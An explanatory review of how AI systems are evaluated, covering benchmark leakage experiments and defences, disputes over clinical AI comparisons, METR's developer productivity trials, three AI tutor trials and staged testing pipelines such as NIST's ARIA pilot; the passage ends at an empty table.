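*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of leakage with 2,048 small programming tasks. Each task had four possible answers, and a model could not work out the right one without having seen it. Singh trained two versions of each model on the answers to different halves of the tasks, so for every task, one version had seen the answer and the other had not. The versions scored about 25% on tasks whose answers they had not seen, as expected from guessing. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. Since the training data repeated each answer 64 times, the experiment is better evidence that leakage raises scores than of how much it typically raises them.

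*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect of leakage on real benchmarks. A small model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six tests, mostly in mathematics. The same model averaged 53.3% when trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the tests, and 61.2% when trained on 1.2 million clean examples. About 3,700 leaked examples therefore produced more than half of the improvement that came from 80 times as much clean data.

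A few copies among billions of words may do much less. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, 2026) trained small models from scratch on web text containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference to the number of problems solved, but at about 100 copies the scores jumped to near the maximum. At that point the test made up about 2% of the largest model's training text, far more than accidental leakage would probably produce. But that model had only 344 million parameters, and larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, so ten copies might matter more for a commercial model.

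The gains in that experiment vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the text. In Singh's experiment, the gains remained after rewording because the leaked answer was still correct.

Spiesberger and colleagues found that a leak can also raise scores on questions that did not leak. They replaced 500 of 10,000 training examples with reworded questions from half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. In all three models, accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than with clean training data. The models had apparently learned how to handle MuSR's type of question. Scores on a related test of detective stories mostly did not improve, although one model was near chance on that test, so a real gain might not have shown up there.

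The researchers call this amount of leakage realistic, but they based it on how often MBPP's simple problems have duplicates in Olmo's data. They found no duplicates of MuSR there, so the result applies best to benchmarks with common types of question.

### Does leakage change rankings?

If every model was trained on about the same share of a test, the scores are too high but the models' order is still roughly right. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, checked this using existing results for 47 public models on four benchmarks, with each question in its original wording and in a paraphrase. A model that has memorised the original should do worse on the paraphrase, while one that has the skill should do about equally well on both.

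Comparing scores on the original questions with scores on paraphrases detected most deliberate leaks. Models that other researchers had trained on the test questions scored on average 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases, after adjustment for differences in difficulty. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, one of these models fell 17 places when ranked on the paraphrases. For the 47 public models, the rankings on the original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only three of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed clear signs of an unequal leak.

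This is reassuring about large differences between models, but less so about small ones. The 47 models range from very weak to fairly strong, which makes a high correlation easy to get. At the top of a leaderboard, three places can matter a lot. The models are also old, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that their method cannot detect leakage that all models share, and that a company could evade it by training on paraphrases. Their main comparison missed the models trained on paraphrased test questions, although a second comparison with newly written questions detected them.

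### Defences and their weaknesses

BIG-bench's task files contain a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that should not appear anywhere else. Companies can search their training data for the string and delete any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on such a file. The method depends on companies doing the search, and it misses copies of the questions without the string, such as a blog post explaining a BIG-bench puzzle, which would probably omit it. A model that cannot reproduce the string may therefore still have seen the questions.

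Overlap searches look for runs of text that appear in both the training data and the test. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) searched synthetic data for any sequence of ten words or word fragments shared with a test item. In the worst case, the search flagged 5,991 of 10.5 million documents, or 0.057%, which the paper calls negligible. But a language model had produced these documents by rewording web pages, and overlap searches miss reworded text. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried standard filters on the semantic duplicates they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. The small share of flagged documents is also not very reassuring, because a few thousand documents could cover every question in a benchmark.

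Outsiders can search for overlaps only if the developer publishes the training data. Liang and colleagues often didn't know what the models they tested in HELM had trained on, so they listed all the evidence of leakage they knew of in Appendix G. They say they have only a limited understanding of how contaminated the models are, and they knew very little about the training of text-davinci-002, the most accurate model in the first round. Relying on disclosure can also make a developer who looks for leaks and reports them seem to have a worse problem than one who says nothing. Spiesberger and colleagues make a similar point about Olmo, whose leaks could be found only because its developers were so open.

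Rewording test questions makes memorised text less useful, but it can also change how hard the questions are. Xiao and Cheng found that models not trained on the HellaSwag test questions scored about 21 points lower when the questions were reworded. Without those models for comparison, a researcher would have concluded that nearly every model had memorised the test. Newly written questions avoid the old wording, but they take more work and may also differ in difficulty.

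LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add recent questions so that users can test a model on material published after its training data ends. This protection is temporary because the next model may train on those questions. It can also fail for a new programming problem if the problem is a variation on an old one in the training data. Separately, a model's score can change from month to month because the new questions are easier or harder.

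Private test sets keep the questions off the web, which is one reason MedHELM's makers and Cognition use them. But to test a commercial model, they normally have to send the questions to the company that runs it and trust it not to train on them. Outsiders also cannot check private questions for mistakes, and the audits of SWE-bench Verified showed how common such mistakes can be. Secrecy does not stop a company from training on similar questions, which was enough to raise scores in the MuSR experiment.

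### General and clinical AI tools

A dispute over medical AI shows how hard it is to rule out leakage. In June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published a comparison in *Nature Medicine*. They tested three general models against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools that answer clinicians' questions from medical sources. The general models did better on 500 questions from MedQA, the licensing exam benchmark, and 500 from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations.

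In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected to using public benchmarks without checking for leakage or including unpublished questions. Another thought it highly likely that the models had trained on the benchmarks. Both were also concerned that OpenAI had made HealthBench, since an OpenAI model had come first.

The researchers responded by adding 100 questions that clinicians had asked the hospital's private GPT system during routine care. Twelve clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 4, three to each answer, without knowing which system had written them. The benchmark scores below come from eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, and the clinicians' ratings come from the review file.

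| | MedQA | HealthBench | Clinicians' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | over 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | over 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The general models stayed ahead of the clinical tools on the private questions, and all 12 clinicians rated them higher, so leaked copies of MedQA and HealthBench cannot fully explain their lead. Leakage may still have raised the benchmark scores, but we can't tell by how much from the private test because it uses different questions and a different scale. GPT-5.2's large lead on HealthBench disappeared on the private questions. That would be expected if OpenAI's models were especially well suited to OpenAI's benchmark, but there could be other reasons.

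The models had probably been trained on answers to many of the clinicians' questions, since doctors often ask about the same drugs and diseases. That doesn't make the test flawed, because a doctor looking up a dose wants a tool that has been trained on the right answer. The same overlap is a problem for an exam score, which is supposed to show how well the model would do on other questions.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking, so the private questions did not settle which kind of tool is better. The study used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, and 149 doctors compared pairs of answers in their own specialties. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. This margin was −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and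 −21.1 for GPT-5.5.

In both studies, the questions came from the kind of tool that won. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians may ask the two kinds of tool for different things. That cannot fully explain the disagreement, because OpenEvidence also won when the doctors compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions. The studies also differed in how they graded answers, how they accessed OpenEvidence and which versions of some models they tested. OpenEvidence ran the survey for the second study, and only 149 of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the evaluation. About half of those 149 had OpenEvidence accounts, but the result was similar for those who did not.

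*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared ten systems on standardized and real-world cases. Eight did worse on the real-world cases, but OpenEvidence scored 0.447 on them, up from 0.363 on the standardized ones, and ranked first. Leakage could explain this pattern, but the standardized cases could also be easier for general models.

The dispute also shows that keeping a test private makes its results harder to reproduce. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the NYU researchers released only sample questions, and that UpToDate complained that others could not reproduce the result. Feng and colleagues published all their questions, so anyone can check them, but future models may train on them. In both studies, clinicians judged written answers and did not use them to treat patients, so both are intrinsic evaluations.

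### Leakage in workflow studies

Workflow studies that use new cases are largely safe from leaked answers, because a model released last month cannot have trained on a customer's email from this morning. But the training data may still include material related to the case. A developer might use a model to fix a new bug in a well-known open-source project when the model has already trained on most of the project's code and documentation. Any time saved is real, but a company with private code might save less, because the model has not trained on that code.

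Studies with staged cases are less protected from leakage. If researchers publish a set of acted consultations with the doctors' notes, later models may train on them, and a new study that reused the consultations would then overestimate how well the software handles new patients. The same can happen when a company tests a support assistant on old cases whose solutions are on its public help pages.

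Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that leakage may not matter if developers can train models on all common tasks. This is a good argument when the work is repetitive. An assistant trained on a thousand password problems is useful because most customers have the same problems. But a benchmark score inflated by leakage is still a poor guide to how the assistant will handle an unusual problem.

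### When the control group uses the tool

In a trial, contamination means that people in the control group get the treatment. A worker assigned to go without an assistant may open a chatbot on their phone or ask a colleague who has access. This makes the two groups more similar.

Suppose that a task takes 100 minutes without a tool and 80 minutes with it, a true saving of 20%. Everyone in the treatment group uses the tool, but so do 30% of the control group, with the full benefit. The control group's average is then:

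0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94 minutes

The difference between the groups is 14 minutes, which is 14% of the time the task really takes without the tool. Researchers would normally report it as a percentage of the control group's average, which is about 15%. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the trial also needs about twice as many people (1 / 0.7² ≈ 2.04).

| Control group using the tool | Control group's average | Difference | Apparent saving | Sample needed |
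|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 min | 20 min | 20.0% | 1× |
| 10% | 98 min | 18 min | 18.4% | 1.2× |
| 30% | 94 min | 14 min | 14.9% | 2.0× |
| 50% | 90 min | 10 min | 11.1% | 4.0× |

If the researchers know how many people in each group used the tool, they can correct the estimate as in the Alibaba trial. Dividing the 14 minutes by the difference in use between the groups (100% − 30% = 70%) gives 20 minutes again. But control participants who used the tool against the rules may not admit it. The correction also gives the effect only for people whose use depends on which group they are in, and those who find a way to use the tool regardless may benefit most.

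A study doesn't always need to ban the tool in its control group. If 30% of a company's staff already use the tool on their own accounts, the 14-minute difference is a good estimate of the gain from giving it to everybody. The 20-minute figure is the effect of using the tool compared with not using it at all. METR has found it hard to recruit developers who will work without AI, a problem the next section discusses.

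Control participants may also use AI without meaning to. Most of the control group in Bean's trial of medical advice used a search engine or a health website. Google now shows AI-written summaries above many search results, and in the NYU study these summaries scored 3.27 on the clinicians' questions, about the same as the two clinical tools. A new trial comparing a chatbot with ordinary web searching would therefore partly compare one AI system with another.

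## When does a workflow study mislead?

A properly randomized workflow study can still mislead readers about what a system does for most people. METR's two trials with software developers are good examples, partly because METR was unusually open about what went wrong in the second.

### Developers who felt faster but were slower

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced developers to do real work on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, that were meant to take no more than two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

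The developers completed 246 tasks this way between February and June 2025 and were paid $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They usually recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

The researchers estimated the effect with an equation that, in outline, is:

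log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and the change in completion time is eᵇ − 1. The forecast accounts for some tasks being harder than others, which makes the estimate more precise. The results are easiest to compare for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 min |
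| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 min |
| Developers' forecast before starting | 76 min |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 min |
| Measured | 119 min |

In the trial, AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%, while the developers believed it had saved them 20%. The interval comes close to including no effect, so the slowdown is not certain. But even if the true figure were only 2%, the developers' estimates would be off by 22 percentage points. The trial is therefore better evidence that developers misjudged the effect of AI than that AI slowed them down.

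Domenic, one of the participants, is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He did 19 tasks over about a month of weekends, nine of them with AI. Two of those nine took much longer than he had forecast. Speeding up some slow tests took 4 hours 7 minutes instead of 30 minutes, and writing a large batch of new tests took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of one hour. He wondered whether the coin flips had been unlucky, but he had misjudged tasks in both directions, with and without AI. He accepts that only the average over many tasks is very informative.

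His account suggests why AI could feel faster without being faster. He found that trying to get the AI agent to do all the work felt like a game and was more fun than writing dozens of similar tests himself. But the agent ignored the project's conventions, got stuck on simple errors and sometimes went so far wrong that he had to restart it. Without AI, he simply wrote code he knew well. He also says the screen recording kept him from getting distracted, so neither condition was quite like an ordinary weekend's work.

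### Objections to the first trial

A common objection is that the developers had too little practice with the tools. Although 93% had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes several replies by one of the trial's authors. One is that the expert forecasters knew how much experience the developers had and still predicted a large speedup. This reply is weak because the experts may have underestimated how much practice matters.

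Another reply is that developers with extensive AI experience might have become worse at working without it. They would then show a larger benefit from AI, but only because their unassisted work had become slower. The author also concedes that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, and that the trial provides no evidence about those.

Domenic doubts that inexperience mattered much, because he found the agent easy to learn. But he also thinks it would have been worth writing custom rules and tools if he could have used such agents in his day job, whereas it was not worth doing for nine tasks. A short trial can therefore miss a benefit that comes only after users adapt the system to their work, just as the Nairobi clinics' tool reduced treatment errors more after its first month.

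Becker and colleagues acknowledge that experts working on large, old projects are a special case. They say their result doesn't show that AI is unhelpful elsewhere or that later models would not help the same developers. They examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer for the other nine. Domenic finds three explanations plausible: the size of the projects, the developers' expertise and the unreliability of the AI. A new programmer building a small website might have got the opposite result. An earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues found a 56% speedup, but its task was to write a very basic web server, and the models' training data probably included many of those.

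### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, and METR paid them $50 an hour instead of $150. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported the results in February 2026:

| | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
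|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new data behind this apparent turnaround unreliable. It thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of how much more.

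Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained that people were sharing the result as an 18% productivity boost. That figure came from only ten developers, and the interval around it included a slowdown. It also measures the reduction in time spent, so if the estimate is correct, the developers completed about 22% more work per hour (1 / 0.82 ≈ 1.22).

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part told METR that they had kept certain tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, because a coin flip decided whether he could use AI. The lower pay probably made this worse.

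The effect is easy to see in an invented example. A developer has ten tasks, each of which takes 100 minutes without AI. On six of them AI saves five minutes, and on the other four it saves an hour. The trial's result then depends on which tasks the developer submits:

| Tasks submitted | Average without AI | Average with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100 min | 73 min | 27% |
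| All but two of the AI-friendly tasks | 100 min | 81 min | 19% |
| None of the AI-friendly tasks | 100 min | 95 min | 5% |

The coin flip makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, so 5% is correct for the six tasks that remain. But it is a bad estimate for the developer's work as a whole. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 27%.

Some developers also dropped tasks after the coin flip, which makes the two groups of tasks less comparable. One developer completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. If developers give up mainly on the longest unassisted tasks, the remaining unassisted tasks take less time on average, and AI looks less useful than it is. METR's adjustment for forecast difficulty would correct for this only to the extent that the forecasts were accurate.

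Even the working times were doubtful. Developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while an agent ran, so it was unclear how many minutes to count for each task. Some also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example because they wrote more tests in one.

These problems grow as AI improves, because developers give up more by working without it. METR (2026) considered several alternatives, including shorter trials with higher pay. METR could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each developer used AI for all tasks or none. Developers could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

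### Differences between tasks and developers

METR's claim that the trial understates the speedup depends on developers knowing which tasks AI will help with. In the first trial, their expectations were far too optimistic on average. If they were equally bad at predicting which tasks AI would speed up most, the tasks they held back would benefit about as much as the rest, and leaving them out would not bias the result.

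An independent reanalysis gives some evidence that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found an overall time saving of 6% in the second trial's data. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. However, TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty. Only long tasks can meet that threshold, so AI may just have helped more with longer tasks.

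TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, and the largest saving was 25%. To see how much the missing work might matter, TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their savings were near the top of the observed range. This raised the overall saving to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour AI, but 20% is not an upper limit. If the developer who expected some tasks to take two hours instead of 20 was right, AI would have saved 90% of his time on them, far more than any saving in the data.

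### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys avoid the problem of finding people who will work without AI, but they depend on judgements like the ones that were so wrong in the first trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also used three differently worded questions to ask how AI changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

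Some of these answers seem too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial, although they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

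Surveys generally report larger gains than experiments do, but optimism may not be the only reason. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the tools were better. Only METR's own first trial, as far as it knows, compared beliefs with measured effects for the same people and tasks. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract the 40-point gap from that trial from every survey's estimate.

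Surveys also have the same problem as the estimates of time saved on Codex, which is that people change what they do once they have AI. METR (2026) distinguishes between the speedup on the tasks people did before, the speedup on the tasks they do now, and the gain in value. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) makes the same distinction mathematically.

Suppose an engineer used to fix eight bugs in an eight-hour day. AI cuts the time per bug from 60 minutes to 50. It also lets the engineer build a data dashboard in one hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand, and the engineer thinks the dashboard is worth two bug fixes. The engineer now builds a dashboard and spends the other seven hours fixing 8.4 bugs.

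| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old tasks | 60 / 50 | 1.2 times |
| Value of the day's work | (8.4 + 2) / 8 | 1.3 times |
| Speed on the new tasks | (8.4 + 20) / 8 | 3.6 times |

All three numbers are correct, but only the second measures how much the employer gains. An engineer who considers how long today's work would have taken by hand will give an answer near 3.6. METR suspects that the tasks in its trials were somewhere between the old kind and the new, so it would be hard to estimate value from even an unbiased result.

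### METR's later experiments

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reports a pilot that avoids some of these problems. All participants had eight hours of active human time for the same task, speeding up a model-training program. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

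The pilot's design avoids two of the main causes of the second trial's failure, because nobody had to work without AI and nobody could hold back a task. It also comes closer than most workflow studies to measuring the effect of the model itself. But it compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one improves on working without AI. It also covers only one task, which METR chose and whose result is easy to measure, so it lacks much of the realism that made the first trial valuable.

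METR has also tried to measure AI's effect without a trial. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

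This approach can cover a whole company, but it has no comparison group. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. In the published version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The estimate of AI's effect on the company's work relies largely on benchmark scores, so it has the problems that workflow studies are meant to avoid.

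### Results that age before publication

METR published its first trial in July 2025, about a month after collecting the last data. That is very fast for a field study, but the tools were changing even faster. When Domenic started work in March, Cursor's agent mode had been the default for less than a month. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was an early preview, and he gave up on it after it failed to connect to his test server. He expected the largest gains to come from running many agents at once, which the trial was not set up to measure. By the time METR recruited developers for the second trial, running several agents at once was common enough to make their working times unreliable.

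Results from workflow studies and benchmarks both become outdated, but researchers can update benchmark results much faster than they can repeat a trial. Findings about people probably last longer than estimates of a tool's effect. A better coding agent could turn a 19% slowdown into a speedup within months, but it would not necessarily make developers better at judging how much time they had saved.

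### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomized trials reported in 2026 gave students access to an AI tutor and got very different results. In Sierra Leone, mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations. In Tennessee, they rose by 0.06 to 0.08. At an American university, course grades fell by 0.37. (A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.)

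It would be easy to conclude that AI tutors work in some countries or age groups and not in others. But the trials compared different things:

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Grades 6 to 8, below grade level | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Randomized | 48 classrooms | 53 grades within 18 schools | 30 instructors |
| System | Gemini, in lessons planned around it | Khan Academy exercises with a chatbot tutor | Chatbot on the course website |
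| Control group | Usual lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the chatbot |
| Duration | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Outcome | Independent mathematics test | School district's mathematics test | Final course grade |

#### Sierra Leone

Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, announced the most positive of the three results. Teachers used Guided Learning, a tutoring mode in the Gemini chatbot, in half of their mathematics lessons (Google, *Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). A teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Students could hardly avoid using the tutor, and 69% used it for at least the intended 12 hours.

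The 95% confidence interval for the effect was 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be very small or almost twice the estimate. Google developed the product and led the trial, but an outside company designed the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

Google also reports a gain of 0.38 for students who completed the 12 hours. That figure is probably too high, because it attributes the whole benefit to those students, although others also used Gemini for several hours. Google's separate estimate of 0.016 per hour implies a gain of about 0.19 for 12 hours.

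The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the model. All the teachers had the same training, but only the Gemini classes had tablets or computers, worked in pairs and followed the new lesson structure. The model also changed during the trial, from Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks to Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. Google defends the change as realistic, since any school would get the same update. That is a good argument for using the trial to decide whether schools should use the product, but the change makes the result less useful for comparing models.

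Students who were already good at mathematics gained more. The estimated effect rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation in a student's starting score, so the average effect doesn't show that the gap between stronger and weaker students widened. Google tested students at the end of the programme, so the results don't show how much they would remember a year later.

#### Tennessee

The Tennessee trial lasted much longer. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied daily remedial sessions in which students practised on Khan Academy, a free learning website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available beside each exercise. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but does not supply answers.

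Almost every student (96%) tried the tutor at least once. But the median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat, an education news site, quotes Oreopoulos as saying that the technology is ready for keen students but that most students don't use it as a tutor.

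Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. This comparison is less reliable than the trial because it draws on non-randomized studies of other students. A third group using Khan Academy without Khanmigo would have shown directly whether Khanmigo added to the gains. In 14 of the 18 schools, control students also used other practice software in at least some sessions. The trial therefore compares the programme with what schools already did, so a small difference does not mean that practice software has little effect.

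Sal Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers a larger figure from the same trial, 0.14 standard deviations. Although he founded Khan Academy, his preference is reasonable, because 0.14 is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation, whereas the smaller figures include students who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. A district choosing a programme would want to know both. Neither figure isolates the effect of the AI tutor, Khanmigo, so even the larger one is not evidence that it helped.

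The software also changed during this trial. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically instead of waiting for a click. The researchers detected no change in how often students messaged it, which suggests that having to click was not the main thing keeping students from using it. Khan Academy introduced a larger redesign after the trial ended, so the results may not apply to the current product.

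#### The university trial

The third trial is the hardest to interpret. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which instructors at the University of Maryland would add a chatbot to their course websites in autumn 2025. In the groups where instructors taught the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the chatbot, and participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports that grades across all the courses were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference not significant at the 5% level.

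Only about 15% of the students with access to the chatbot ever tried it, and about 40% of those did so only once, according to Bartanen (2026) in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* If the whole effect came through the students who tried it, their grades would have had to fall by about two standard deviations or more (0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9), which is not believable. Bartanen also notes that only two instructors ended the term with the chatbot in tutoring mode; in the other courses, it just answered questions.

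The offer of a chatbot could have affected students who never opened it, for example if they took it as permission to use ChatGPT for coursework. But chance differences between instructors are at least as plausible an explanation. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few who graded strictly or made little use of the course website could have moved the averages a lot. Final grades are also less independent than an outside test, because the instructors who set them knew whether their students had the chatbot.

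Another trial makes it less likely that AI generally harms university students. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools designed by instructors raised learning by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The trial mostly used supervised pen-and-paper exams, where students could not use a chatbot, and compared each class's change from past results. The two trials also tested different tools, so their results do not contradict each other.

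#### Use and effect

The three tutor trials rank in the same order by result as by how much students used the AI. In Sierra Leone, the lesson consisted of talking to the AI. In Tennessee, doing so was optional within a compulsory session, and at the university it was optional and most students ignored it. The amount of use plausibly explains much of the difference between the first two results, although the students, control groups and teaching methods also differed. It cannot explain the third result, because a tool that hardly anyone uses should have an effect near zero.

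Comparing heavy users of a tool with light users in the same school would not show whether the tool caused any difference between them. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a second study by Jing Liu, who led the university trial. The study followed 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona who had access to Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor. Those who solved more than 50 problems during the year scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. They may have learned from the tutor, or they may have been students who would have practised anyway.

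## How do practitioners use the two together, and what have they learned?

Organisations that build products on language models usually use both benchmarks and workflow studies. They test many models cheaply, drop most of them, and test only the rest with real users. Most published accounts come from companies describing their own products, so they are better evidence of what these companies do than of how well it works.

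### From first screening to monitoring

The details vary, but a typical sequence has five stages.

| Stage | What it can rule out | What moves a model forward |
|---|---|---|
| Broad benchmarks | Models that are clearly too weak, slow or expensive | A score near the best at an acceptable price |
| The organisation's own past cases | Models that fail on its documents, customers or rules | Results at least as good as the current system's |
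| A small group of live users | Faults that appear only in use, such as delays | No serious failures, and people choose to use it |
| Randomized comparison | Models that don't improve the outcome measure | A gain on that measure without a clear loss on others |
| Monitoring | Later breakdowns, such as a faulty update | The model stays in use as long as results hold up |

The first cut should keep plenty of models, because small leads on a leaderboard mean little. The organisation also never learns how the models it rejected would have done with users, so it can't tell if its cut-off was too strict.

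In *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work*, Yan warns that ready-made tests barely correlate with performance in a particular application. This comes from a practitioner's experience, not a measurement, but it is a common reason for adding the second stage. Yan's example is Voiceflow, which used its own test of how well a model sorted users' requests and found a 10% drop in performance when it moved between two 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, even though the newer version was supposed to be an upgrade.

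A small live trial can reveal practical problems, as when staff in the Nairobi clinics noticed that the advice arrived too slowly, but it is much less useful for ruling out rare harms. If 300 conversations produce no serious failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1%. This is the 95% upper limit, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations. At that rate, a service with 10,000 conversations a day would have about 100 serious failures among them.

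Monitoring has no control group, so it is better at detecting sudden breakdowns than small effects. Cursor, the company behind the code editor used in METR's first trial, tracks how often its coding agent fails when it tries to use a tool such as file search. Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that some failures are normal, so Cursor calculates a usual rate for each tool and model and alerts its engineers when failures rise well above it.

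### Three levels of testing at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried a similar combination in a programme called ARIA. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of evaluation. Model testing checks whether a system can do what its makers claim, red teaming has people try to make it break its rules, and field testing examines how people ordinarily use it.

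*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were planning meals, planning travel and discussing a television series without giving away the plot. They stood in for more serious problems. Plot spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

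In model testing, each application received a short fixed list of prompts. The meal planner had to suggest a Fourth of July barbecue for a vegetarian, then for someone with a nut allergy, then "the more raw, the better". Red teamers tried to get recipes containing forbidden ingredients, while field testers planned a meal to suit their own diet. Annotators labelled 508 conversations, and the human testers also filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. NIST (2025) gives three examples:

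| | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
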